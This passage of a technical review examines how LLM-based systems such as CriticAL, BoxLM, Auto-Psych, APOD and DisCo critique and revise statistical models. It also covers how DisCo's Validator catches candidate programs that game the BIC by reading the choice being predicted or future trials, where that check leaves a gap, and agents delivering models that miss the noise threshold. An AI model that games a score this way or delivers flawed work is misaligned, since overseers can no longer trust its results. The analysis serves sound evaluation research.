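CriticAL criticised each model, the reviser proposed new versions, and the models were compared by leave-one-out ELPD. One model counted as better than another only if the difference in their scores exceeded a set multiple of its standard error. A second comparison tested CriticAL against a critic that was given only the model's code.

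| Share of wins | Over 1 standard error | Over 1.5 | Over 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticAL's revision over the initial model | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Initial model over CriticAL's revision | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| CriticAL over the code-only critic | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Code-only critic over CriticAL | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

These shares can't all be fractions of 36, because 29/36 rounds to 0.81 and 30/36 to 0.83. They all match fractions of 17, so the comparison seems to cover only 17 pairs, presumably those in which a discrepancy passed the filter. If so, CriticAL improved 16 of 17 models. It beat the code-only critic on ten and lost on five, with two too close to call. If the two critics were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 30% of the time. These results are strong evidence that a revision can improve on the expert's model, but weak evidence that testing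 against data works better than only reading the code.

The first result also comes from a comparison that favors the revised models. The reviser could work on up to five discrepancies per model and made three attempts at each, and Li and colleagues compare the best of these candidates with a single initial model. The filter also let through corrected p-values up to 0.15, a loose cutoff that they chose after looking at the p-values. They argue that a weak clue may still lead to a better model. A loose cutoff is reasonable if the aim is a higher score, but it gives less protection against unjustified terms.

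Three doctoral students with expertise in statistics compared CriticAL's critiques with an unaided critic's on ten of the pairs, without knowing which was which. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also judged the critiques. The language models preferred CriticAL's critiques in about 97% of cases for transparency, 98% for being specific to the model and dataset, and 76% for being useful to someone revising the model. Their judgments matched the students' completely on the first two criteria and in 80% to 90% of cases on the third.

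The criteria did not include whether the critique was true. One student wrote, "I liked seeing code I could immediately run and check". A critique with code will look more transparent than one without, even if both are wrong, but the code does let a reader check whether the critique is right.

### What a small p-value leaves open

A significant result shows that the model doesn't match the data on one statistic, but not why. Suppose the radon model leaves out the floor where each measurement was taken, and older houses were more often measured in the basement. A statistic that compares old and new houses will then be significant, even if age itself has no effect. A decoy term such as age, which is correlated with the missing term, therefore also passes the test. One way to separate the two is to add floor, refit the model, and test age again. If age is no longer significant, floor was enough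 to explain the difference between old and new houses.

In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how well failed statistical checks identify what is wrong with a model. They wrote 20 small statistical programs, each with a known fault, ran each on ten datasets, and used a simple rule to guess the type of fault from the check that failed. The rule's first guess among seven types was right 61% of the time. Most errors occurred when the simulated data had too little spread, which can result from a count model that allows too little variation, a prior that is too narrow, or a prior that conflicts with the data. No check of this kind can distinguish two mechanisms that predict the same data.

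CriticAL's written critiques go beyond what its p-values show. One critique reports that the skewness of children's test scores is significant and suggests that the assumption of normally distributed scores may be wrong, but a missing predictor with a skewed distribution would produce the same p-value.

The published formula is also one-sided. It counts simulated values that are at least as large as the real one, so p is small only when the real value is unusually high. The missing floor term gives p = 0 when the test statistic is the basement mean minus the first-floor mean, but p = 1 when the subtraction is reversed, in which case the critic misses the misfit. A two-sided p-value, twice the smaller of the two tails, fixes this but requires twice as many simulated datasets, 960 for 24 tests.

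The most debated problem is that the same data serve to fit the model and to check it. An extreme case shows the effect. Take n measurements from a normal distribution with a known standard deviation σ and estimate the mean, with a flat prior. The posterior is centred on the sample mean ȳ, so the mean of a simulated dataset is distributed as

simulated mean ~ Normal(ȳ, 2σ²/n)

Half of the simulated means exceed ȳ, so p is 0.5 for every possible dataset. Under a correct model, a valid p-value would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 across datasets.

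Most statistics are less extreme, but the tendency is general. *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (2014) proves that these p-values vary less than uniformly distributed ones. They cluster towards the middle, so the checks miss real misfits, as *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) describes. *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) argues that the difficulty carries over to models that grow step by step, even when the p-value only serves to suggest the next change.

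The programs of Xu and colleagues show the same pattern. Their checks used four statistics and flagged a program if the real value of any statistic fell in the top or bottom 1%. If the p-values had been evenly spread, up to 8% of the correct programs would have been flagged. None were, but the checks missed 44% of the faulty programs, partly because four statistics can't cover every fault.

CriticAL's false-alarm rate followed the threshold closely, which is slightly puzzling. Using the data twice should push the rate below the threshold, as should the Bonferroni correction when statistics overlap. Too few simulated datasets would push it up, so these opposing errors may have cancelled out.

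The direct remedy is to fit the model to one part of the data and test it on the rest. This restores valid p-values in large samples, but here it leaves data on about 13 dugongs for fitting and 14 for testing. The method in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) keeps more data for fitting. It compares each observation with the prediction of a model fitted to all the others, then combines the results in a way that allows for their dependence.

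Large datasets cause the opposite problem, because a test can reject a model over a very small error. Suppose a model predicts that people choose the left-hand option half the time, and the true rate is 52%. With 100 choices, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and the test will usually miss the error. With 7,680 choices, it is 0.6 points, and the test will usually reject the model. The error is two points in both cases, and whether that matters depends on what the model is for. A critique should therefore report the size of the misfit along with the p-value. Most of the reports that failed Liu and Yang's check would have passed if the check had not required a fault to be of a minimum size.

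### The same checks with newer language models

CriticAL's results all come from 2024 language models, and newer ones may need less help. Xu and colleagues tested this with nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They collected 98 programs that the more capable models had written and that ran without error but described the data wrongly. The reviser repaired 84% of these programs when it received the results of predictive checks and related diagnostics, 71% when it received a written review from another language model that had seen the code and a summary of the data, and 46% when it received no feedback. The checks led to more repairs than the review for four of the nine models and tied with it for the other five, including Claude Sonnet 4.6.

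Auto-Psych, the automated cognitive science system of Prystawski and colleagues, uses an adapted version of CriticAL as its critic. It ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and, for one of its three tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the first task, people choose which of two sequences of coin flips looks more random. In the second, they hear one word, such as "glasses", and guess which of several pictures the speaker means. In the third, they see a few numbers and judge whether another number belongs with them. For each task, the system starts from published theories, written as code.

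The critic reads the code of the best current theory, looks at a sample of the responses and writes eight test statistics. It is instructed to commit to them "from reasoning, not from p-values", and the software computes the p-values only after the critic has finished. If the critic could run tests as it went, it might try fifty statistics and report the best eight, and a correction for eight tests would not account for the other 42.

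The p-values are two-sided, which removes one of CriticAL's weaknesses, but the filter is more lenient than CriticAL's because it counts a statistic as significant if its uncorrected p-value is 0.05 or less. Eight independent tests of a perfect theory would give at least one false alarm 34% of the time. The software also computes the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, but uses it only to mark some discrepancies as stronger evidence.

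The reviser then writes six new theories per round, and the ones that predict best remain candidates. A false alarm therefore wastes an attempt, unless the resulting theory happens to score well.

Prystawski and colleagues first generated responses from a published theory that they had left out of the starting set. The system's best theory consistently came closer to it than the best of the remaining published ones. With human data, the results were:

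- **Coin flips.** After 23,104 choices by 359 people, all three runs had found a theory that predicted the choices much better than any published one. The best compares how often a sequence alternates with each person's own ideal rate, and penalises long streaks and unequal numbers of heads and tails.
- **Pictures.** In a preregistered experiment with 1,108 new participants, the winning theories of two runs beat the best starting theory. The third did not (z = 0.34, far short of significance).
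- **Numbers.** The winning theories predicted existing responses to questions that no run had used, and did so better than the published theories.

These results measure the whole system, so they don't reveal how much the critic contributed.

The new theories are also much more complex. The best one for coin flips has 17 parameters for the group and six more for each person, while the largest published theory had seven in all. To test how much of this complexity was necessary, Prystawski and colleagues removed one mechanism at a time, always choosing the one whose removal worsened predictions least.

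Most, but not all, of the complexity was useful. In the picture task, removing the first five mechanisms made almost no difference. One of them made people's preference for an object depend on whether it appeared in colour or in black and white, although none of the pictures was black and white. The reviser's instructions had listed a greyscale variable among the available inputs, making it an accidental decoy. The same instructions had warned against parameters for "a manipulation no trial varies".

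The critic could not have detected that this term has no effect. Data simulated with and without it are identical, so every test statistic gives the same p-value in both cases. Posterior predictive checks can show that a theory lacks something, but finding a term that has no effect requires an ablation, and Auto-Psych's loop does not include one.

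## Constraints that the system does not obey

A false constraint is a restriction in a scientific model that rules out something the real system does. A critic may propose one as a correction, or the reviser may write one into the code unasked. These restrictions take four main forms:

| Kind | Example | What the model can't represent |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter bound | A dugong's final length is at most 2.5 m | A population whose adults average 2.65 m |
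| Sign | Protein A can only activate protein B | Cells in which A inhibits B |
| Fixed constant | The exponent in a growth law equals 1 | Growth that follows a different exponent |
| Functional form | Growth depends only on the current population size | A decline followed by a recovery |

A hard constraint is stronger than a mistaken prior. If a prior only makes the true value unlikely, enough data can still pull the estimate there. But a hard constraint gives every value it excludes a prior probability of zero, and zero times any likelihood is zero, so no amount of data can move the estimate to an excluded value.

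### Why the error is hard to see

A false constraint is harder to detect than a surplus term because it has no estimate of its own in the output. A researcher can find a surplus term by name in the code, delete it, refit the model and see whether the predictions get worse. With a false constraint, the output lists only the best values within the limits, even if values outside them would fit better. Fitting also shifts the other parameters to compensate, which biases their estimates.

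Suppose a critic advised limiting L∞, the final length in the von Bertalanffy growth equation, to 2.5 m. Without the limit, the best-fitting curve for the 27 dugongs has an L∞ of 2.65 m, a growth rate k of 0.14 per year and a typical error of 9.0 cm. With it, L∞ stops at 2.5 m and the typical error rises by only 1.6 cm, to 10.6 cm, but k rises by about 75%, to 0.25 per year. The problem is easy to miss because the equation is still a standard one and 2.5 m sounds reasonable for a dugong. The residuals give the best clue, because the five oldest animals are all longer than 2.5 m and the curve is too low for every one of them.

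A false constraint can also lead to unjustified terms. Li and colleagues tested BoxLM on a simulated population of predators and prey. In the textbook Lotka–Volterra equations, predators multiply in proportion to b × c, where b is the number of prey and c the number of predators. The simulation used b × c^0.95 instead, so the textbook exponent of 1 was wrong. In one published program, BoxLM kept the exponent at 1 and added three mechanisms that the simulated system did not have: a carrying capacity for the prey, a limit on how fast predators can catch them, and crowding among the predators. BoxLM's programs still predicted the unseen part of the simulation better than the textbook equations did, so the mistake could not have been detected from a poor score.

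Human modellers make the same kind of error. Ecologists often require that all species in a model coexist and that their numbers return to equilibrium after a disturbance. A model with these restrictions can't describe an ecosystem that is losing a species. *Ecosystem knowledge should replace coexistence and stability assumptions in ecological network modelling* (2024) argues for using knowledge of the particular ecosystem instead, such as limits that experts set on each population's size and rate of change. A language model trained on the older literature may well suggest the same restrictions.

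### Falcons that can only rise or only fall

BoxLM's clearest failure concerns 40 yearly counts of peregrine falcons in the French Jura, from 1964 to 2003. The population declined at first and later recovered. Given a description of the data and the column names, BoxLM chose logistic growth, the standard equation for a population with limited room:

dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K)

P is the population, r the growth rate and K the carrying capacity, the number of birds the area can support. With a positive r, there are two cases:

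- **P starts below K.** The bracket is positive, so the population rises towards K.
- **P starts above K.** The bracket is negative, so the population falls towards K.

The population never crosses K, because growth is zero there. If r is negative, a population below K falls towards zero and one above K keeps rising, instead of approaching K. The curve never changes direction, so no values of r, K and the starting population can make it fall and then recover.

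An equation in which growth depends only on the current population cannot produce a fall followed by a rise, so replacing logistic growth with another textbook curve of this type would not help. Suppose the falcons fall from 60 pairs to 20 and then climb to 150. They pass 40 pairs twice, once on the way down and once on the way up, but the equation gives only one growth rate for 40 pairs.

BoxLM's program had a leave-one-out ELPD of −173.11 on the real counts, against −142.19 for the expert's, which means a typical year's count was about half as probable under BoxLM's program. The critic's prompt contained each year's count and predicted mean, which was enough information to spot the misfit, but the search still ended with logistic growth after three rounds.

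### What the labels are worth

To see how much the choice depended on background knowledge, Li and colleagues removed the description and replaced the column names with labels such as x₀ and y. They did this only for simulated versions of the data, which the experts' programs had generated. They ran the same test on deaths after heart surgery on babies in twelve hospitals:

| Data | Labels | Expert | BoxLM |
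|---|---|---|---|
| Falcons, real | Kept | −142.19 | −173.11 |
| Falcons, simulated | Kept | −130.48 | −179.06 |
| Falcons, simulated | Removed | −130.48 | −136.39 |
| Surgery, simulated | Kept | −39.80 | −38.38 |
| Surgery, simulated | Removed | −39.80 | −63.72 |

Without labels, BoxLM fit a quartic polynomial to the falcon data, a + bx + cx² + dx³ + ex⁴, which can fall and then rise. Its score was close to the expert's.

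Removing the labels from the surgery data made the fit worse. With labels, BoxLM used a model in which each hospital has its own death rate and the rates cluster around a common value. It also treated deaths as a share of operations, which imposes the true constraint that a hospital can't have more deaths than operations. Without labels, BoxLM fitted a quadratic curve to two anonymous columns. The loss of 25 points means that a typical hospital's result is about eight times less probable under this model.

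A variant of BoxLM that carried its critiques forward differently showed the same pattern. Removing the labels raised its score on the simulated falcons from −177.15 to −127.32 but lowered it on the simulated surgery data from −38.45 to −58.72. Background knowledge can therefore supply true constraints as well as false ones, and hiding it from the language model does not always improve the score.

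The falcon label does not make the mistake inevitable either. In another run on the real counts, BoxLM had the labels but saw the data only as plots. It scored −143.45, almost as well as the expert. The early decline may be easier to notice in a plot than in a table, but a single search could also have done better by luck.

The polynomial can extrapolate badly. If time is measured from the middle of the record and the x⁴ term adds 10 falcons in 2003, it adds 52 in 2013 and 168 in 2023. If the coefficient is negative, the term subtracts as many, and the curve may eventually predict fewer than zero birds. Leave-one-out scores barely test this weakness because nearly every omitted year has neighbours on both sides. Fitting the model to the years up to 1993 and predicting the last ten would be a better test.

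A more useful revision would keep the logistic model's carrying capacity and drop only the false assumption that r is constant. The population could then shrink while r is negative, for instance because a pesticide is killing birds, and recover once r becomes positive.

### Testing a bound by widening it

The simplest way to test whether a bound influences the estimates is to move it and refit the model. If the bound was holding the estimates back, they move past the old limit, and otherwise they stay where they were.

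The 3 m limit on L∞ in BoxLM's dugong program passes this test. The best-fitting L∞ within the program's limits is 2.59 m, and raising the L∞ limit to 10 m doesn't change it.

The same program contains another bound that does matter. It restricts t₀, the age at which the curve would reach zero length, to between −5 and 5 years. The best-fitting t₀ lies exactly at −5. After widening the range, a least-squares fit gives:

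| | t₀ limited to −5 or above | Wider range |
|---|---|---|
| t₀ | −5.0 years | −7.3 years |
| L∞ | 2.59 m | 2.65 m |
| k | 0.19 per year | 0.14 per year |
| Typical error | 9.4 cm | 9.0 cm |

A limit of −5 on t₀ can be too tight, even though no dugong starts growing five years before birth. t₀ is the point where the curve reaches zero when extended back past the youngest animal, not a biological event, and an equation that describes dugongs well from age one onwards may describe earlier growth badly. The bound raises the estimated growth rate by more than a third while barely changing the fit. BoxLM's program still scored slightly higher than the expert's, so the problem could not be detected from the score.

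One refit shows whether a bound matters. A likelihood profile also shows how strongly the data favour one side of it. The researcher fixes the parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time and records the best log-likelihood. For L∞, with k and t₀ free to take any value, the profile is:

| L∞ fixed at | Best k | Typical error | Log-likelihood below the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
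| 2.50 m | 0.25 | 10.6 cm | 4.4 |
| 2.65 m | 0.14 | 9.0 cm | 0 |
| 2.80 m | 0.09 | 9.6 cm | 1.7 |
| 2.90 m | 0.08 | 10.2 cm | 3.5 |
| 3.00 m | 0.06 | 10.9 cm | 5.2 |

The usual 95% range includes every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. It ends just above 2.8 m, so a limit of 3 m excludes little that the data support, while a limit of 2.5 m excludes the whole range, including the best estimate.

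For t₀, moving from −7.3 to −5 lowers the log-likelihood by only about 1.2 units. The data therefore do not rule out −5, but they don't justify making it the limit either. If a profile is almost flat, the parameter is not identifiable, and its estimate depends on the choice of limits.

### Simulating before fitting

Widening a bound can't repair a false functional form. Prior predictive simulation can expose a false form before any fitting. The software draws sets of parameter values from the prior, runs the model with each set and records the output. A researcher or a critic lists in advance behaviours the model must be able to show and others it must never show.

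For the falcons, the list would include a decline followed by a recovery. None of a thousand noise-free curves from the logistic model would have that shape, however wide the priors. This check has to leave out the noise because random scatter can make a falling curve seem to recover.

For BoxLM's dugong program, the list would rule out negative lengths. The prior on t₀ is uniform between −5 and 5, so in 40% of draws t₀ is greater than 1 and a one-year-old dugong has a negative length. The prior also excludes the best-fitting value of t₀.

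To test a fixed constant, make it a free parameter and see whether the estimate returns to the original value. Ferrara, Soucail and colleagues (2026), in *APOD*, describe a case in which a language model did this. Their program, also called APOD, writes models of drug concentrations and tumour growth. For tumours in 66 untreated mice, it started from the Gompertz law, a standard growth curve, and added an exponent γ:

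dS/dt = λS × [log(K/S)]^γ

S is the tumour's size, K its limiting size and λ a growth rate. The ordinary Gompertz law fixes γ at 1. The fit gave a γ of 0.60 with a standard error of about 0.007, so 1 was far outside the plausible range for these mice. The new equation also fitted mice that APOD had not used to develop it.

APOD shows that knowledge-based criticism can help a search as well as narrow it. Its language model assesses the residuals, whether the data can determine each parameter, and whether the model is plausible. In simulations where the true structure was known, APOD recovered it in 96% of runs, compared with 88% when the same language model chose by score alone. A conventional program that searched a fixed library of equations missed one of the five tumour growth laws in every run.

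### How much biology the language models know

A constraint based on background knowledge is only as reliable as that knowledge. *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models* (Tewari, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models know about the reactions inside cells. It used three signalling networks that researchers had assembled by hand and checked against experiments. The networks describe how heart muscle cells enlarge, how fibroblasts (cells that build connective tissue) become active, and how cells respond to stretching.

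GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 received the list of genes in each network and named direct interactions among them, 20 genes at a time. For each interaction, they stated which gene acts on which and whether the effect is stimulating or inhibiting. Each language model did this ten times per network. A similar test used the core metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*.

The language models recovered 24% to 65% of the interactions in the signalling networks and 64% to 91% of the metabolic reactions. They did well on pathways that many cell types share and worse on the control of genes in a particular cell type. A constraint about general cell biology is therefore more likely to hold than one about a specific tissue.

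Tewari and colleagues also turned the signalling networks into equations and predicted the results of published experiments, such as how heart cells respond to a hormone. The hand-built models were right in 77% to 95% of cases, and the language models' networks in 6% to 33%. The simulations of the language models' networks kept only the interactions that matched the hand-built ones, so the failures could come from missing interactions but not from wrong ones. Leaving out an interaction constrains the model by fixing one gene's direct effect on another at zero. Restoring the unmatched interactions helped substantially only for the fibroblasts.

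In the metabolic networks, the language models set some bounds directly. They labelled each reaction as reversible or irreversible, and the software allowed a reversible reaction to run at any rate from −1,000 to 1,000 and an irreversible one only from 0 to 1,000. A wrong label can change the prediction of what the cell can live on. For example, *E. coli* has to run several steps of sugar breakdown backwards to grow on succinate. If a language model labels one of those steps irreversible, the metabolic model predicts that the bacterium can't grow.

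Most of the metabolic networks either predicted no growth on any food source or had no workable solution. Tewari and colleagues suggest that gaps in key pathways may be responsible. Wrong reversibility labels may also have contributed, but the recovery scores did not measure how often those labels were right.

One journal reviewer objected that the first version of the study reported only recall, the share of known interactions that a language model finds. A model could score well on recall by listing many interactions, most of them wrong. The reviewer also pointed out that some apparent false positives might be real interactions missing from the hand-built networks.

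In response, Tewari and colleagues added precision, the share of proposed interactions that appear in the reference network. Accuracy would have been uninformative because the heart network has 106 nodes and therefore 11,236 possible connections, of which only 191 are in the reference network. A program that proposed no interactions would be 98% accurate. Precision varied widely among the three language models and was generally highest for Gemini. Tewari and colleagues agreed that some of the supposed errors could be genuine discoveries, so precision may understate the share of proposed interactions that are correct.

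Recall does not have this problem and is more relevant to constraints. The combined answers from all three language models still missed 33 of the heart network's 191 connections. A critic's claim that one component does not affect another may therefore reflect only a gap in the language model's knowledge.

### Bounds that language models propose

Language models tend to be overconfident about numbers, so the parameter ranges they propose may be too narrow. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models for population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, with a 95% interval for each. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, and more reasoning did not consistently help. If a reviser used intervals like these as hard bounds, more than half would exclude the true value.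 The rate may differ for parameters of scientific models, which may be easier or harder to estimate than survey results.

Language models seem to predict the sign of an association more reliably than its size. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025), they identified the direction of associations correctly, but many of their moderately informative priors were too narrow and agreed poorly with the data.

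Signs can still go wrong in models with several predictors. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked language models to estimate regression coefficients from the names of the variables. For a partly simulated data set on California house prices, Claude Opus 4.7 got two of the eight signs wrong. Zou and Liu attribute much of the error in such estimates to confusing a variable's effect on its own with its effect when the other variables are held fixed. For example, houses with more bedrooms generally cost more, but between two houses of the same size, the one with more bedrooms has smaller rooms and may be cheaper. A critique that calls for a positive coefficient on bedrooms may therefore be wrong when the model also includes house size.

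Asking again is a poor way to catch these errors. Zou and Liu found that errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded prompts and language models from different companies. The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer.

Some fitting loops already rely on limits of this kind. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) describes DisCo, in which a language model writes both the equations and the parameter bounds, and the fitting software searches only inside those bounds. DisCo's validator checks other things, such as whether a model uses future outcomes to predict a choice. DisCo also prompts the language model to remove parameters whose estimates hardly vary between people. A false bound that held most people's estimates at the same limit might therefore lead DisCo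 to delete a real mechanism.

*LLM-Guided ODE Discovery and Parameter Inference from Small-Cohort Aggregate Data* (2026) describes AgentODE, a loop that treats a simulation as invalid if any quantity leaves a predefined plausible range. When none of the proposed parameter distributions yields a usable score, the language model receives a report of the violations and proposes corrected distributions. This is sensible if the ranges are right, but if a range is too narrow, the loop can reject the true parameter values before comparing them with the data.

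A correct model should miss the data by about as much as the measurement noise, so when researchers know the noise level, a larger error is another warning sign. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026) examined 39 runs in which agents delivered badly calibrated models of physical systems. In 37 of them, the agent's own reported errors were above the noise threshold. In 23 of those, the agent mentioned the excess error or a limitation of the model's structure in its report but delivered the model anyway. One recurring mistake was in the input used for fitting, which made even the correct parameter values miss the data by more than twice the noise. Adjusting the parameters could not have fixed this.

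When the evidence for a bound is weak, a soft prior is safer. Zou and Liu centred each coefficient's prior on the language model's estimate and chose the width that gave the highest marginal likelihood. If the estimate conflicts with the data, the prior widens and the estimate loses influence. With this method, a badly wrong estimate did about a quarter as much harm as it did with a standard weak prior.

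The language models' estimates improved predictions on six of 18 further problems and worsened them on four. A rule that either fully accepted or fully rejected each estimate accepted one of the harmful ones. Mixing the language model's prior with a broader one, and weighting each by how well it explained the data, kept the loss to at most 7.5% on every problem.

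## Models that fit well but break the rules of the domain

A revision can fit the data better because it breaks a constraint that the real system obeys. The oldest of the 27 dugongs is 15 cm shorter than the longest one, which is two and a half years younger. A revision could bring the growth curve closer to both animals by letting length fall in old age, but adult dugongs don't shrink like that.

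A score alone cannot reveal this fault. The ELPD depends only on the probabilities a model gives to the observed data, so two programs that give the same probabilities get the same score, even if one uses information that nobody had at the time or makes impossible predictions for conditions that nobody measured. Held-out data help only if they differ from the fitting data in a way that reveals the fault. Measurements of more old dugongs would probably expose a growth curve that predicts the animals shrink with age. More trials of the same experiment won't expose a model that uses the answer as an input, because the new trials contain the answer too.

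### Predicting a choice from the reward that followed

Suppose a person chooses between two buttons 100 times. Button A pays out 80% of the time and button B 20%, but the person picks at random. No valid model can predict the choices better than one that gives each button a probability of 0.5.

Now a reviser adds a line that reads the reward from the same trial. If the trial paid out, the model predicts A with a probability of

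0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

and if it didn't, the probability of A is 0.2. The table compares the two models by the Bayesian information criterion, BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L, where k is the number of free parameters, n the number of observations and L the likelihood. Lower is better.

| | Honest model | Model that reads the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the actual choice | 0.5 on every trial | 0.8 on about 80 trials, 0.2 on about 20 |
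| Log-likelihood | −69.3 | −50.0 |
| Free parameters | 0 | 1 |
| BIC | 138.6 | 104.7 |

The second model scores 34 points better, and its lead would be about the same on 100 new trials. But it makes no sense as an account of the person, because the reward came after the choice and can't have influenced it. The model fails only when it is used to predict a choice in advance, because the reward it needs as input doesn't exist yet.

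### DisCo's tasks and its four rules

DisCo, the program by Kwon and colleagues that writes models of human behaviour, includes a defence against such models. It works on data from three tasks:

- **Planning.** In each of 200 trials, 548 people made one choice that led, with 70% or 30% probability, to one of two further choices, and the second choice sometimes earned money.
- **Learning.** In each of 90 trials, 386 people picked one of three options. One option paid out 80% of the time and the others 20%, and the good option changed every 15 trials.
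- **Memory.** After studying a list of words, 1,358 people saw about 100 old and new words and said whether they had seen each one before.

In each prompt, DisCo shows Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight language model from 2024, two of the better programs so far and asks for improved ones. DisCo has no critic that writes about misfits. Each run produces 200 candidate programs, and Kwon and colleagues did five runs per condition with different random seeds. The software fits each candidate to the first half of each person's trials and computes the BIC on the second half. The final scores come from the 20% of participants whose data the search never used.

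Before fitting, each candidate has to pass a validator, which is a program or separate language model that rejects candidates that break stated rules. DisCo's Validator is a program with four:

1. **Determinism.** The same data and parameters must always give the same predictions. A program that draws random numbers gets a different score every time, and a search that keeps the best scores will keep the lucky draws.
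2. **Independence of action.** The predicted probability of a choice must not depend on that choice. One rejected program added a bonus to the value of the option the person was about to pick. With two equally good options, a bonus of 1 and a choice sensitivity of 5, this trick gives the right answer a probability of 99%.
3. **No future peeking.** The prediction for a trial must not depend on later trials.
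4. **No negative indexing.** In Python, position −1 in a list means the last item. A program that looks up "the previous choice" on the very first trial therefore gets the person's final choice.

To test the third rule, the software picks trials at random, corrupts the data that come after each one, and runs the model again. If the prediction for the chosen trial changes, the model must have used the later data. The test doesn't involve reading the code, so it can detect this error even in programs that are hard to read.

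As Kwon and colleagues define the test, however, the corruption starts with the trial after the one predicted. That leaves a gap, which the model with the two buttons falls through:

| Data corrupted | Model that uses only the past | Model that reads this trial's reward | Model that reads the next trial's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later trials | Prediction unchanged | Prediction unchanged | Prediction changes |
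| Later trials and this trial's reward | Prediction unchanged | Prediction changes | Prediction changes |

The independence rule doesn't catch a model that infers the choice from later events, because such a model never reads the choice itself. DisCo's prompt forbids using the current reward, but a prompt can't enforce this. A complete test would corrupt the choice and everything after it. In the planning task, this includes which second choice the person reached, because that reveals the first choice 70% of the time.

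A safer design withholds the forbidden data from the model. DisCo does this in the memory task, where the generated function receives only each word's status as old or new, not the responses. For a learning task, the software could call the model one trial at a time and pass it only data from earlier trials.

### DisCo's scores

Each run in the table starts from either a standard model of the task or a minimal one that makes no assumptions about the task. The figures after ± are standard deviations over the five runs.

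| Task and standard model | BIC of the standard model | DisCo, starting from it | DisCo, minimal start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, model-free | 257.89 | 221.16 ± 1.75 | 240.54 ± 8.07 |
| Planning, hybrid | 255.22 | 221.32 ± 2.83 | 240.54 ± 8.07 |
| Learning | 76.06 | 74.49 ± 2.20 | 70.64 ± 0.15 |
| Memory | 61.81 | 56.03 ± 1.93 | 51.95 ± 0.04 |

The model-free model learns only from rewards, while the hybrid also plans ahead using the 70% and 30% odds. DisCo's advantage is large in the planning task, but both standard models there are simplified versions of published models. They leave out, among other things, the tendency to repeat one's last choice. The best program DisCo developed from the hybrid adds a bias against repeating an unrewarded choice, so part of its gain may come from making up for what the simplification removed.

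Kwon and colleagues also ran GeCCo, the earlier cognitive-modelling program, with the same language model and number of candidates as DisCo. All five DisCo runs on each task ended with a valid model, compared with three of five for GeCCo. Of GeCCo's roughly 1,000 candidates per task, 69 to 149 used the choice they were supposed to predict. GeCCo also lets the language model write the code that computes the likelihood, and some of its programs gave choice probabilities that didn't sum to one. DisCo computes the likelihood with a fixed function that the language model can't change.

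The difference in validity between GeCCo and DisCo is more robust than the difference in scores. In the memory task, when the software fitted models to one half of each person's trials and scored them on the other, GeCCo's valid models had an average BIC of 838, far worse than DisCo's 56 (lower is better). When the software fitted and scored models on the full sequence, GeCCo did better, with 77 to DisCo's 90.

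### What happens without the Validator

An ablation removes one part of a system to measure what it contributes. Kwon and colleagues removed the Validator, the Cleaner or both in the planning task. The Cleaner looks for parameters that add nothing. These are the resulting BICs:

| Starting model | Both | Validator only | Cleaner only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 221.16 ± 1.75 | 218.07 ± 3.22 | 199.41 ± 38.05 | 158.35 ± 65.54 |
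| Hybrid | 221.32 ± 2.83 | 222.34 ± 4.13 | 195.09 ± 33.26 | 224.52 ± 3.51 |

Removing the Validator usually looks like an improvement if models are judged only by their score. Six of the 20 runs without it ended below 200, while none of the 20 runs with it got below 212. The lowest score was 36.76, which requires a model to give the actual choice a probability of more than 90% on average, over about 200 choices per person. The best models that passed the Validator manage about 60%. People's choices in this task are probably not predictable enough to reach 90%, so the search should have flagged the score of 36.76 as suspicious instead of selecting that model as the best.

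Kwon and colleagues suspect that rule-breaking produced the low scores. They report how often accepted candidates broke rules, but not which final models did. Without the Validator, 7% to 18% of accepted candidates gave random predictions and 1% to 2.5% used the choice they were predicting. Those shares are small, but the search selects for low BIC, so a single such program can become the best result. The search then shows that program to the language model as an example to build on.

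The prompt had banned random numbers and the use of the current choice, so telling the language model the rules was not enough to make it follow them. When the Validator program enforced the rules, deleting the prompt's list of constraints barely changed the score (220.23 against 221.16).

The Validator seems to keep the results stable from run to run, although the paper credits the Cleaner. In the paper's results, the standard deviation stays between 1.75 and 4.13 whenever the Validator is on, and it exceeds 33 in both conditions that have only the Cleaner.

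As a further test of plausibility, Kwon and colleagues correlated people's fitted parameters with their age and IQ. With the hybrid start, the weight on planning was lower in older people and higher in people with higher IQs in all ten runs that had the Validator. The same was true in nine of the ten runs without it, including one with a suspiciously low BIC of 139.72, so sensible correlations don't show whether a model has a leak.

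### The Cleaner

Two parameters can affect a model's predictions in nearly the same way. In many learning models, a learning rate α controls how much each reward raises an option's value, and a sensitivity β controls how strongly values affect choices. If α is small and values start at zero, each reward adds about α to the value, and choices depend almost entirely on the product α × β. A learning rate of 0.02 with a sensitivity of 10 then predicts nearly the same choices as 0.04 with 5, so we can learn little about the person from either number.

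The Cleaner periodically checks the fitted parameters across people. It flags any pair of parameters whose estimates correlate above 0.9 and any parameter that hardly varies between people. The language model is then told to remove or merge only the flagged parameters, and DisCo keeps the simpler program if its BIC is about as good.

The Cleaner can also flag a real effect as a problem. People who learn fast may also choose more consistently, in which case a high correlation reflects how people behave rather than a defect in the equations. A mechanism that works the same way in everybody will look useless by the second criterion.

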